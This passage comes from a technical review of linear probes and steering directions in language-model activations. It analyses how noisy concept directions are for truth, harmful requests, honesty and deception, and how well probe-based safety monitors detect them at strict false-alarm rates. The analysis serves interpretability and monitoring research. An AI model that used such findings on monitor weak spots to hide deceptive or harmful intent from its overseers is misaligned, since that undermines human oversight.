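Results from a single layer can mislead, because the fitted direction may carry a different feature at another layer. Poulis and colleagues follow two directions, general truth and polarity, through the layers, using a method from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024). Scores along the general truth direction are high for true statements, whether affirmative or negated. Scores along the polarity direction are high for true affirmative statements and false negated ones, so a probe along it labels true negated statements false and false ones true.

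At layer 7, the polarity direction accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounts for about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction accounts for more than the polarity direction, whose share declines in later layers.

These percentages aren't comparable with the 17% for single facts, because they are shares of the truth-related variance, whereas the 17% is a share of the total variance in the activations. A direction could hold a third of the truth-related variance but only a tiny part of the total. The layer-by-layer figures do show that in early layers, much of the variance along an apparent truth direction comes from sentence polarity. In a dataset without negations, the variance would look like a property of truth.

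### Harmful requests

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, measured the angle between a harm direction and the first principal component of benign prompts in twelve small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Their activations have 896 to 2,048 dimensions. He represented each prompt by the maximum value of each coordinate across its tokens, at a layer chosen by accuracy on validation prompts. The harm direction is the difference between the mean activations of 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. The angle averages 81.7 degrees and ranges from 76.2 to 87.3.

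Llorente-Saguer correctly calls this angle nearly orthogonal, but the phrase could mislead readers about the variance. Variance depends on the squared cosine, the fraction of the direction's squared length that lies along the component, which is 2.1% for 81.7 degrees. Two random directions in d dimensions have an expected squared cosine of 1/d, which is between 0.05% and 0.11% in these models. The harm direction therefore overlaps with the highest-variance benign direction about 20 to 40 times as much as expected by chance. Llorente-Saguer's control is consistent with this chance level, with the harm direction at an average of 88.1 degrees from a random vector, a squared cosine of 0.11%.

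The variance along a direction is the sum, over all principal components, of each component's variance times its squared cosine with the direction. If the first component carried 30% of the benign variance, its squared cosine of 2.1% with the harm direction would alone give that direction 0.6% of the variance, more than five times the average share even in the narrowest model. A first component with about 5% of the variance would be enough to match that average, and the largest components in the truth data above all exceeded 5%. Because this variance is measured only among benign prompts, it is noise in the strict sense and excludes the gap between harmful and benign prompts.

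The accuracy of random directions provides a second way to estimate the noise. Comparing accuracies alone can't separate a wide gap from low noise, but we can calculate the expected gap along a random direction. In d dimensions, its square is on average 1/d of the squared gap along the mean difference. If noise were equal in all directions, d-prime along a random direction would therefore be smaller by a factor of about √d. Llorente-Saguer reports a mean AUROC of 0.975 for the mean difference, which corresponds to a d-prime of 2.8. With equal noise in a thousand dimensions, a random direction would have a d-prime of about 0.09 and an AUROC of about 0.53.

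The random directions in fact average 0.64. They separate the classes far better than they should if they were as noisy as the harm direction. Written out, the ratio of the two noise variances is

noise along harm direction / noise along random direction ≈ d × (d-prime of random / d-prime of harm)²

Over the twelve models, this ratio averages about 50. Individual values range from 3 to 150, as expected when each model is tested with a single random vector. The average is probably somewhat too high, because the test prompts include sources that were absent from the fitting data. Their own mean difference may point partly in another direction, which would make the formula overstate the noise along the fitted direction. Even so, only a large error could bring the ratio down from 50 to 1.

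Some or all of this overlap may come from the small sample rather than the concept, because sampling error pulls a mean difference toward the highest-variance components. The random-direction figures imply that the within-class variance, summed over all dimensions, is about three times the squared gap between the class means. If the first component accounted for 30% of that variance, sampling error alone would produce a squared cosine of about 2%, as much as Llorente-Saguer observed. The true harm direction may therefore be closer to a right angle with the first component than the fitted direction, which is the one a monitor has to use.

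### Honesty and a thousand other concepts

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) provides enough data to estimate the noise for a much wider set of concepts. It defines 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, or real pursuit of a goal and reward hacking (exploiting the reward without achieving the goal). Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres. Residual-stream activations are averaged over each story's tokens after the first 50, and the concept vector is the difference between the two sides' means.

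They did not set out to measure noise, but two of their checks reveal it. In the first, they extracted each vector twice from separate samples of stories and compared the two results. With 8 stories on each side, the median cosine between the two versions was 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. With 128 stories it was 0.91 to 0.93. Each version is the true mean difference plus sampling error. Let g be the length of the true mean difference, T the within-class variance summed over all dimensions, and N the number of stories on each side. The squared length of the error is then about 2T/N. In thousands of dimensions, the errors of two independent samples are nearly perpendicular, so

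cosine ≈ g² / (g² + 2T/N)

Solving for T gives a value between 4.5 and 6.3 times g². The samples of 8 and 128 stories give almost the same range, which suggests that the formula fits the data well.

The other check is accuracy on held-out stories. The median AUROC is 0.81 to 0.93 for vectors from 8 stories and 0.985 to 0.997 for vectors from 128. Sampling error lowers the AUROC by mixing noisy directions into the vector:

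1 / d-prime² ≈ s²/g² + 2Q/(N g⁴)

Here s² is the within-class variance along the true mean difference, and Q is the sum of the squared variances along the principal axes of the within-class covariance. AUROCs at two sample sizes give two equations for these two unknowns. Solving them with the lowest AUROCs together, and then with the highest together, gives an s² of 0.055 to 0.07 times g². The error-free direction would then have a d-prime of about 4. This fits the AUROC of 0.997 to 0.999 that Scherbakov and colleagues report for vectors built from four languages and tested on the fifth.

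Dividing s² by T gives a within-class variance share of roughly 0.9% to 1.6%. An average direction has a share of 0.024% in the Qwen and Llama models and 0.028% in the Gemma model, so the typical concept direction is about 30 to 65 times as noisy as an average one. This conclusion holds even if the estimate has large errors, because average noise along these directions would require a d-prime between 25 and 30, which would make the median AUROC indistinguishable from 1.

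With shuffled labels, however, the mean difference between two random groups of stories has an expected share of the within-class variance of Q/T², which is between 2% and 11% from the same figures. The concept directions are therefore two to seven times quieter than the directions the same procedure would find in pure noise, so its bias toward loud directions can't explain how quiet they are.

Both comparisons make sense if a small part of the space holds nearly all of the variance. Noise spread evenly over about ten to sixty dimensions, and absent from the thousands of others, would produce a shuffled-label share of 2% to 11%. A random direction lies mostly in the dimensions with almost no variance, while a concept direction lies mostly in the part the model uses, though away from the axes with the most variance. A direction with any connection to the content of the text may therefore be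 unlikely to have less variance than a random direction.

The concept vectors also overlap, which is a plausible source of the noise. In Qwen3-8B, the median cosine between the vector for warmth and the other 1,035 vectors is 0.163. Its square is 2.7%, more than a hundred times the chance value. Scherbakov and colleagues find that six shared axes hold about two thirds of the squared length of the median concept vector. The largest axis runs from good to bad, with trust and collaboration at one end and exploitation at the other. If a story is pleasant for reasons unrelated to honesty, its honesty score will tend to shift too. The superposition hypothesis predicts this interference, and training has not removed it here.

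The estimates describe the median of the 1,036 pairs, and deception may differ. One of the 19 pairs about truthfulness and deception, truthfulness versus lying, is among the slowest 5% of all pairs to settle on a stable direction in all three model families. That group also includes loyalty versus betrayal and alignment with a goal versus pursuit of a proxy for it. Slow convergence means that the gap is small compared with the total spread of the paired differences, so the gap seems to be relatively narrow for several of the concepts that matter most to a safety monitor. For truthfulness versus lying, a partial explanation is that the two sets of stories use similar words, and across the 1,036 pairs, similar wording goes with slow convergence.

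The spread depends on the texts. Stories in five languages vary more than stories in one, and averaging over a whole story removes noise that would affect a monitor of single tokens. The stories also come in matched pairs that share characters and setting. When Scherbakov and colleagues kept the pairs together in their samples, vectors computed from 250 pairs agreed much more closely, with a cosine of 0.988 to 0.990. By the same formula, matching removes about three quarters of the variance, but all of it would still affect a monitor of single texts.

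### Word-level concepts and the output vocabulary

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) make the strongest claim that concepts occupy low-variance directions, in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*. They tested 17 base models on 27 concepts, each defined by pairs of words: verb forms, male and female, country and capital, English and French. They ran each word through the model alone and took the mean difference in final-layer activations between paired words as the concept vector.

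Acharya and colleagues compared these vectors with the covariance of the unembedding matrix, not of activations. The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its vector with the final activation. The variance along a direction therefore indicates how strongly, and how differently, the token scores respond when the activation moves that way. Strictly, it is an average square rather than a variance, because they don't subtract the mean vector first. A low value means that moving along the direction has little direct effect on the choice of the next token, but activations may still vary widely along it in real text.

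Acharya and colleagues sort the principal axes of this covariance from highest to lowest variance and add up a concept vector's squared length along them in that order. Their spectral center of mass is the fraction of the vocabulary's variance covered by the axes needed to reach half of the vector's squared length. A random vector is spread evenly over the axes, so it takes the first half of them to reach that point. Those axes hold most of the variance, so random vectors score 0.758 on average. Concept vectors average 0.926. In the smallest Qwen 2.5 model they score 0.997, which means half of the vector's squared length lies along axes that together hold 0.3% of the variance.

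In 14 of the 17 models, concept vectors score clearly above random ones. The exceptions are the two Llama 3.2 models and OLMoE. In the Llama models, concept vectors score about the same as random ones (0.738 against 0.748, and 0.771 against 0.771). In OLMoE they score lower (0.620 against 0.736), which means they lie in higher-variance directions than random vectors do.

Acharya and colleagues nonetheless describe the effect as present in all 17 models, because a second measure, the Gini deviation, is negative in every one. It is the area between the accumulation curve and a diagonal, which represents a vector whose squared length is distributed in proportion to the variances. Random vectors don't behave that way, and in the nine Qwen models with a reported random baseline, they also score between −0.16 and −0.21. A negative value alone is therefore not evidence that concept vectors lie disproportionately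 along low-variance directions. The relevant evidence is that concept vectors in those nine models score on average 0.13 lower than random ones.

The random-vector baseline also weakens one of the checks on whether subtracting paired words creates the effect. In Qwen2.5-3B, the mean difference has a Gini deviation of −0.272, compared with −0.175 for random vectors. The weights of a logistic regression, which does not subtract paired words, have a deviation of −0.185, only about a tenth as far from the random baseline as the mean difference. Directions from sparse autoencoders score between −0.19 and −0.28 in two Gemma models and one Llama model, but it is hard to judge how much of that is an effect without random baselines on the same scale for those models.

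Whether a concept appears to lie along high-variance or low-variance axes depends as much on how its vector is built as on which covariance is used. In four models, Acharya and colleagues also built concept directions by subtracting the output vectors of paired words. These directions lean toward the high-variance axes, with Gini deviations of +0.05 to +0.10, whereas random pairs of tokens have deviations of −0.07 to −0.12.

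They explain the pattern by proposing that models encode grammar along high-variance axes and meaning along low-variance ones. Tests in which they injected parts of concept vectors support this in some models but not in others. They also trained classifiers to recognize parts of speech from the highest-variance tenth of the axes and from the lowest-variance tenth. The highest-variance tenth did better in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points, and worse in both Qwen 2.5 models. The difference is small given that the highest-variance tenth accounts for 26% to 40% of the variance and the lowest for about 2%, so variance in this spectrum is evidently a poor guide to where information can be read.

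None of the 27 concepts concerns safety, and Acharya and colleagues leave open whether more abstract concepts such as honesty follow the same pattern. They also say that the covariance of activations may have a different structure, and the estimates for truth, harm and the story concepts suggest that it does. The studies don't contradict each other, because a direction can be noisy in a model's middle layers and still have little direct influence on the next word.

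### How one huge coordinate makes everything else look quiet

Variance shares and spectral positions compare a direction with the total variance, which a single coordinate can dominate. Acharya and colleagues note that a few outlier dimensions hold a disproportionate part of the variance in transformers. In an extreme form, called massive activations, a few coordinates reach values hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones at particular tokens, often the first in the text.

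Suppose every text has 100 tokens, one coordinate is 1,000 at the first token and 0 at the other 99, and each of the other 4,095 coordinates has a variance of 0.25. Across all tokens, the first-token coordinate has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000², or 9,900, while the others total about 1,024. That one coordinate then holds 91% of the variance, and each of the others holds 0.0023%, about a tenth of the average share of 1/4096. A researcher who compared an ordinary concept direction with that average would call it low-variance. Without the first tokens, the same direction has a share of 0.024%, which is about the average.

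Random directions only partly solve the problem. Their average share is still 1/4096, but a few directions that happen to overlap with the huge coordinate raise it, and the median share in this example is only about half the average. A fair comparison uses the median of many random directions, or leaves out the tokens or coordinates that cause the skew.

This problem is less likely to affect the truth and story measurements, because Poulis and colleagues use only the final token of each sentence and Scherbakov and colleagues drop the first 50 tokens. Any remaining outliers would make concept directions look less noisy relative to the average, so they can't explain why these directions are noisier than average. In the task of counting over five cities, one direction perpendicular to the truth direction holds 43% of the variance. Without it, the average share per direction falls to 0.014%,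 and the noise along the truth direction rises from 32 to about 57 times the average.

The table sets the measurements side by side. "Estimated" marks noise figures that follow from published AUROCs on the assumption of normal scores.

| Concept | Variance measured | Baseline | Is the direction low in variance or noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of simple facts (Poulis and colleagues) | Total variance of final-token activations, layer 25: 13.6% to 29.3% | Average of 0.024% | No. Noise would be average only at a d-prime of 47 or more |
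| Truth of counting over five cities (Poulis and colleagues) | Total variance: 1.1%. Within-class, estimated: 0.8% | Average of 0.024% | No. Noise about 32 times the average |
| Truth of arithmetic (Poulis and colleagues) | Total variance: 0.5% to 1.0% | Average of 0.024%, or 0.1% over dimensions with any variance | No. At least 5 times either average |
| Harmful requests (Llorente-Saguer) | Squared cosine with the first benign component: 2.1% | Chance value of 0.05% to 0.11% | Not shown. More overlap than chance, perhaps from sampling error |
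| Harmful requests (Llorente-Saguer) | Within-class variance, estimated | Random directions in the same models | No. Noise about 50 times as high, with wide uncertainty |
| 1,036 concepts, including honesty (Scherbakov and colleagues) | Within-class variance, estimated: 0.9% to 1.6% | Average of 0.024% to 0.028% | No. Noise 30 to 65 times the average |
| The same concepts (Scherbakov and colleagues) | Within-class variance, estimated: 0.9% to 1.6% | Mean differences for shuffled labels, 2% to 11% | Yes. Two to seven times quieter |
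| 27 word-level concepts (Acharya and colleagues) | Position in the spectrum of the output vocabulary: 0.926 | Random vectors, 0.758 | Yes in 14 of 17 models, but not a measure of activation variance |

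## Whether correcting for noise makes probes detect better

If concept directions are noisier than average, less noisy directions nearby may carry part of the same concept. A probe that gives those directions more weight should then make fewer errors than the plain mean difference. The Fisher discriminant does this, so comparing it with the mean difference indirectly tests how uneven the noise is. Researchers have run versions of this test for harmful requests and, less cleanly, for truth. The gains are mostly small, but the noise could still be uneven.

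### How much a correction could gain

Let aᵢ be the fraction of the mean difference's squared length that lies along principal axis i of the within-class covariance, and sᵢ² the noise on that axis. Dividing the squared d-prime of the Fisher discriminant by that of the mean difference gives

gain² = (Σ aᵢsᵢ²) × (Σ aᵢ/sᵢ²)

The first factor is the average noise over the axes, weighted by how much of the mean difference lies on each. The second is the average inverse noise, with the same weights. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the product is 12.85 × 0.85 = 10.9, so d-prime rises by a factor of √10.9 ≈ 3.3. If the noise is the same on every axis where the means differ, the product is 1 and the correction doesn't change d-prime.

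Correcting for noise can therefore improve detection by a large amount only if a concept's mean difference has components in both high-noise and low-noise directions. If the concept lay only in low-noise directions, there would be nothing to correct. Correction wouldn't help either if the concept lay only in equally high-noise directions. A large gain in detection would thus be good evidence that part of the concept lies in low-noise directions, but a small gain would leave the question open.

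### Estimating the covariance

The formula uses the true covariance, but researchers have to estimate it, and the estimate exaggerates how uneven the noise is. If the true noise variance is 1 in every direction and there are twice as many examples as dimensions, the estimated variances range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The Fisher discriminant then favors directions whose estimated noise is low by chance. With normal noise, and even with the exact mean difference, it achieves on average only a fraction 1 − d/n of the squared d-prime that the true covariance would give, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, it takes about 8,000 examples to keep half of the squared d-prime and about 41,000 to keep nine tenths, but many probing datasets have a few hundred.

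Shrinkage reduces the damage by averaging the estimated covariance W with a simpler matrix. The Ledoit–Wolf method uses

(1 − α)W + αvI

where v is the average variance per dimension. It computes α from the data, and α is larger when the estimate is less reliable. This has the same form as the regularized family described earlier, except that the researcher no longer picks the strength by hand. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) shrinks towards the diagonal of W instead, which keeps the variance of each coordinate and weakens only the correlations between coordinates.

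Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tested several of these choices in a detector of harmful prompts. They fit one direction per layer and measured the cosine between it and the last-token activation. They summarized the curve across layers in seven numbers, such as its final value and how steadily it rises, and passed these to a small neural network. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts caught, on a scale from 0 to 100.

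| Direction fitted at each layer | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| Fisher, no shrinkage | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| Fisher, variances only, correlations ignored | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 |
| Mean difference | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| Fisher, small fixed penalty | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 |
| Fisher, Ledoit–Wolf | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

The best correction beats the plain mean difference by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Without shrinkage, the correction is far worse than a random direction. With only 100 training samples, the unshrunk version scores 52.1, compared with 79.6 for Ledoit–Wolf. Mohammad and Bayazıt recommend Ledoit–Wolf especially when data are scarce, but in their results the small fixed penalty does better at 100 samples, scoring 81.7.

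Correcting each coordinate's variance separately does slightly worse than no correction. Any gain from the full correction must therefore come from accounting for correlations between coordinates, which are the hardest part to estimate.

The gain of 0.5 to 0.8 points probably understates how much correction improves a single probe. Random directions already score within ten points of the best method, because the network combines measurements from every layer and can make up for a poor direction. The correction accounts for 5% to 9% of the gap between random directions and the best method. The scores also match the averages over all eight benchmarks in the study. Only one of those benchmarks comes from the same source as the training data, so the study is a weak test of how much correction helps on such data.

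### A small gain in AUROC and a large one in the tail

Llorente-Saguer provides a cleaner comparison, with one probe at one layer in each of twelve small models. He labels the plain mean difference "LDA", which can mislead because the abbreviation usually stands for linear discriminant analysis, Fisher's method. No probe in the study uses the covariance.

The competing probe starts at the mean difference and adjusts it step by step to raise a smoothed version of AUROC on the training prompts. For each pair of one harmful and one benign prompt, the smoothed version uses an S-shaped function of the difference in scores instead of only checking which prompt scores higher. This method can reduce the influence of noisy directions without estimating a covariance. The final direction is on average only 9.1 degrees from the mean difference. Mean AUROC rises from 0.975 to 0.982, and the detection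 rate at 1% false alarms rises from 0.706 to 0.797.

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. False-alarm rates below 1% cover only one hundredth of the curve's width, so raising the detection rate by nine points throughout that range adds less than 0.001 to AUROC. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold depends on only the seven or eight highest-scoring of the test set's 750 benign prompts, so those few prompts determine how many harmful ones the probe catches.

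Most of the gain in detection at a 1% false alarm rate is what we would expect from the AUROCs if scores were normally distributed. The two AUROCs correspond to d-primes of 2.77 and 2.97, which would give detection rates of 67% and 74%. Other classifiers can detect far less at this false alarm rate than we would expect from their AUROC. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, has an AUROC of 0.94 on the same prompts. If its scores were normally distributed, it would catch about 44% of harmful prompts, but it catches 30%.

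The gain also varies by model, which the averages don't show. In six of the twelve models, the optimized probe catches 14 to 19 percentage points more of the harmful prompts, and in the other six it catches at most 2.5 points more. Five of the six large gains come from Qwen models probed at layer 22 of 24. The only other Qwen model, probed at layer 10, gains less than one point. The noise may be more uneven close to the output, but twelve models probed at different layers aren't enough to establish that.

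Some of the test prompts come from sources that were absent from the training data. On prompts from the two training sources alone, the average AUROC rises from 0.986 to 0.992, which corresponds to a rise in d-prime from 3.1 to 3.4. If sampling error played no part in this gain, the noise variance would have to differ by a factor of at least 2.6 among the axes that the mean difference occupies. A factor of 2.6 is modest, but the actual factor could be larger.

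Three features of the experiment limit the gain. The search makes little further progress once the training prompts are well separated, because the S-shaped function is almost flat for large differences in score. Separating the prompts is easy with 100 per class and about a thousand dimensions or more. The amount of data also matters, because the mean difference stops improving at about 50 prompts per class, while the optimized probe is still improving at 100.

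Llorente-Saguer also chose each model's layer by how well the mean difference performed on validation prompts. This favors layers where noise does little harm to the mean difference and excludes those where a correction might matter most. Between layers 2 and 20 of the Qwen2.5 models, both the mean difference and the optimized probe fall below an AUROC of 0.80. A third probe, which scores a prompt by the angle between its activation and a fitted direction, stays above 0.95 in the same layers. The angle doesn't depend on the activation's length, so variation in length may be the noise that impairs the other two probes. In Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector, scaling each activation to length one adds 1.2 to 1.5 points, about twice as much as correcting for covariance.

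### Removing the harm direction and refitting

Llorente-Saguer then asked whether the harm signal is concentrated in one direction or spread over many. He deleted the mean difference from the activations of four instruction-tuned models and trained a new optimized probe on what remained. The AUROC fell from about 0.99 to an average of 0.60, and was close to chance in two models. He concludes that the signal is concentrated.

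The result would look much the same however many separate features contributed to the mean difference, because removing that difference leaves linear probes with no signal to use. Marks and Tegmark quote the theorem behind this, which Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved. When class averages are equal, the best linear predictor under any convex loss, including logistic regression's, gives every example the same output. A refitted probe can succeed only if the averages differ somewhat in the test data, or if it exploits a difference in the shape of the two distributions. The smoothed AUROC is not a convex loss, so a probe trained on it could exploit a difference in shape.

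The AUROC that remains after deletion is also unstable. With last-token activations, it averages 0.78 after refitting, but for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct the study reports both 0.81 and 0.60 for what appears to be the same test.

Studies of deception have used a different procedure and reached the opposite conclusion. Researchers train a classifier, delete its weight vector from the activations, train another classifier on the remainder, and repeat. With this method, *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) finds about 20 linear directions that encode deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and nearly 100 in two larger models. In a related test, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) report in *Beyond Liars' Bench* that repeated deletion leaves average performance unchanged, and they take this as a sign that the representation is partly distributed.

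Counting directions this way does not necessarily show that deception is more spread out than harm, because deleting a filter, such as a classifier's weights, leaves most of the mean difference. If each deleted direction has a cosine of 0.2 with what remains of the mean difference, one deletion removes 4% of its squared length, and 17 deletions remove about half. The same data could yield one direction or dozens, depending on whether the researcher deletes the pattern (the mean difference itself) or the filter.

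### The harm direction depends on how tokens are combined

In the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer compared harm directions from max-pooled activations, which keep each coordinate's largest value over the prompt, with those from the activation at the last token, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. At the same layer, the two directions are 73 degrees apart on average. Deleting the last-token direction changes the max-pooled probe's AUROC by at most 0.02.

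Each of the two directions still works on the other's activations, which gives a rough measure of how uneven the noise is. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, where both methods use the same layer, the last-token mean difference has an AUROC of 0.986 on last-token activations. The max-pooled direction reaches 0.975 on the same activations, although its cosine with the mean difference is only 0.31. If the gap between the class means points the same way in the test data as in the training data, the max-pooled direction captures about 31% of it. Its d-prime is almost the same despite the smaller gap, so the noise variance along it must be less than an eighth of that along the mean difference. The same calculation for Gemma-3-1B gives about a sixth.

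These figures agree with the earlier estimate that harm directions are much noisier than random ones. A direction that captures a modest part of the gap between the class means, but otherwise lies in low-noise directions, can detect harm nearly as well as the mean difference. Whether a probe gains from combining the two depends on how correlated their errors are. If the errors were unrelated, the combined d-prime in the Qwen model would be about 4.2, and the probe would catch about 97% of harmful prompts at a 1% false alarm rate. The optimized last-token probe catches 86%. Either the two directions mostly fail on the same prompts, or the optimization starts at the mean difference and doesn't move far enough from it to find the better combination.

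The choice of token and format can matter more than the choice of probe. Adding the chat formatting raises the detection rate of the optimized last-token probe from 0.69 to 0.91, more than twice the average gain from optimizing the direction. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) studies another concept, whether a conversation has high stakes, and finds that last-token probes consistently do poorly and that methods that use every token do best.

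The direction also depends on the layer. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, tracked mean differences for 17 concepts through the layers of 29 models. The cosine between a concept's mean differences at the start and end of the range of layers where it takes shape averages 0.285, whereas sampling error alone would leave it at about 0.97. A statement about the noise along "the harm direction" therefore applies only to one layer and one way of combining tokens.

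### Truth probes

The covariance correction came into this literature through Marks and Tegmark's work on truth. They worried that logistic regression would miss the direction along which a model represents truth, because it tilts away from noise. They proposed the mass-mean probe, which scores a statement by its projection onto the mean difference. They add the covariance correction, which turns the probe into a Fisher discriminant, only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, since the noise in other datasets may differ.

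This division makes sense, but it means that they never ran both versions on the same data. They found that on new datasets the uncorrected probe is about as accurate as logistic regression in the two larger Llama-2 models, but less accurate in the smallest, which has 7 billion parameters. Their 2023 experiments don't show how much the correction helps where it should help most.

Newer comparisons on matched data can't reveal a benefit from noise correction, because the probes already score at or near the maximum. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained four probes on statements about animals such as "The salmon is a fish": logistic regression, a support vector machine (which looks for the widest margin between the classes), a mass-mean probe and a small neural network. On held-out statements about animals, all four have an AUROC of 1.0 in Llama-3.1-8B. They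 score between 0.50 and 0.58 in a copy of the model with random weights, so the probes alone don't produce the result. Even if noise correction doubled d-prime from 5 to 10, AUROC would rise only from 0.9998 to 1.

According to *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), correct answers and hallucinated ones, which the model invents, differ mainly in their average activation, so a regularized logistic regression is enough to detect hallucinations. This is a reason to prefer linear probes to more complex ones, but not to prefer the plain mean difference to other linear probes, because when two classes differ only in their averages, the best linear probe is still the Fisher discriminant.

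### Deception probes

No study seems to have compared a plain mean-difference probe with a covariance-corrected one (a Fisher discriminant) for deception on matched data. Sadeghi and Becker test a range of probes between the two, but for truthfulness and sentiment. The closest substitute for the corrected probe is logistic regression, which also adapts to noise but differs from a Fisher discriminant when there are few examples.

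Bajwa and Poesio fit a mean difference and a logistic regression to the same activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Logistic regression detects deception and high-stakes situations better, while the mean difference is better at detecting sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. They base these conclusions mainly on test data that differ from the training data. They rescale every coordinate to the same variance before fitting the logistic regression, so part of its advantage could come from the rescaling.

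Logistic regression's largest advantage over the mean difference is in the study by Moustafa and colleagues, who trained probes on ordinary lies and tested them on four other kinds of deception. In one test, a model has to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. On this test, at the deeper of two layers in a Mistral model, logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.84 and the mean difference 0.44. At the earlier layer, they have 0.76 and 0.62. On the other three kinds of deception, both probes are often near or below chance, so there is little to compare. The mean difference may have failed because it followed a feature of the training lies that the test lies lack, rather than because of noise.

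### Why the gains are small

Simple true and false statements are too easy to separate for the test to show whether correcting for noise helps. A useful test would need harder statements, such as the counting tasks on which the truth probe of Poulis and colleagues reaches only 0.82, and would need to report detection rates as well as AUROC.

Poor estimation is a large part of why correcting for noise does little to improve harm detection. Performance collapsed without shrinkage, which shows how quickly errors in the estimated covariance can outweigh the benefits of using it. The optimized probe was also still improving at the largest training set size. With a few hundred examples, a method has to stay close to the mean difference to be reliable, which limits how much it can improve on it.

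It is harder to argue that the noise is even, because the comparison of pooling methods implies at least a sixfold difference in noise variance between two directions that detect harm about equally well. Correcting for noise could still bring only small gains if the mean difference lies mostly among axes of similar, high noise, as it appears to in the estimates for harm and for the thousand story concepts. In that case the noise is very uneven across the whole space but fairly even where the concept is, and correcting for it helps mainly at the strict thresholds that a monitor would use.

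## Whether steering works along the directions that probes prefer

Correcting a probe for noise turns it away from the mean difference and toward lower-noise directions. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering along those directions generally changes a model's output less than steering closer to the mean difference. The evidence for refusal and other safety behaviors is thinner, because researchers have mostly steered along the mean difference alone or compared it with a probe on very few prompts. Steering also fails for many behaviors, especially when the noise along the mean difference is large relative to the gap between the means.

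### Reading a concept and changing it

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but later layers may not use that information. If a later layer uses only one weighted sum of the activation, moving the activation at a right angle to those weights does not change that layer's output. A probe can still detect the concept along such a direction if something that varies along it correlates with the concept.

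To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activation, by steering or by a swap, and observe the output. A swap takes two texts, such as the names of two people, one born in the 1920s and the other in the 1980s. It replaces the first activation's score along the direction with the second's and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. If the model uses the direction to predict birth year, its prediction for the first person should move toward the 1980s.

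Deleting the direction tests whether the behavior depends on it. A direction that works for steering can still fail this test. For example, if a mean difference consists mostly of tone, a large enough push along it changes the output, but deleting it may leave the behavior largely intact. Later layers may also restore what the deletion removed, so the behavior can survive even if the model normally uses the direction.

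Swaps use only values that occur naturally, which ties their effect to the variance. If the output changes by r for each unit moved along the direction, and the scores have standard deviation σ, then the scores of two random texts typically differ by √2σ and

typical effect of a swap = √2 × r × σ

Swapping values along a low-noise direction therefore has a small effect unless the output is unusually sensitive to that direction. Steering doesn't have this limit, since the researcher chooses the size of the push, but a large push in almost any direction will disrupt the model. A fair comparison between directions has to hold that disruption constant.

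### A sweep from the best probe to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker did this for the regularized family of directions, which runs from a noise-corrected probe to the mean difference. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer slightly before the middle. They used TruthfulQA (817 questions with 5,882 true and false answers) for truthfulness and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment. They computed each direction on about half of the data and tested it on the rest.

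The steering effect for truthfulness is the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, the model reads the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect is the change in the log-odds of positive versus negative words. To measure the side effect, Sadeghi and Becker apply the same steering while the model reads 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, and calculate how much its next-token probabilities change. They then compare all directions, each at the strength that produces the same small side effect.

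In the table, λ is in units of the average within-class variance per dimension. The last four columns give steering effects, scaled so that steering along the mean difference has an effect of 1. The probe and the steering prompts used different texts in the main runs and the same format in the matched runs.

| Concept and model | λ of best probes | λ of best steering | Effect at λ = 1, main | Effect at λ = 1, matched | Best steering direction, main | Best steering direction, matched |
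|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 1–3 | 316 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3 | 32 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3 | 32 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

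In all six cases, the best steering directions are closer to the mean difference than the best probes are. The best probes have an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and the mean difference only 0.60 to 0.89. Noise correction therefore helps far more here than in the studies of harmful requests. Even the least favorable pair of figures, 0.89 and 0.96, gives a 1.4-fold rise in d-prime, and where the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.60, d-prime rises about sevenfold. If sampling error played no part, the noise variance would have to differ by a factor of at least 6 among the axes that the mean difference occupies, and by a factor of about 190 in the extreme case. Part of the difference between true and false answers thus seems to lie in directions much less noisy than the rest.

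We can also estimate how much noisier the mean difference is than the best probe. The gap along a probe is the length of the mean difference times the cosine between the two, so

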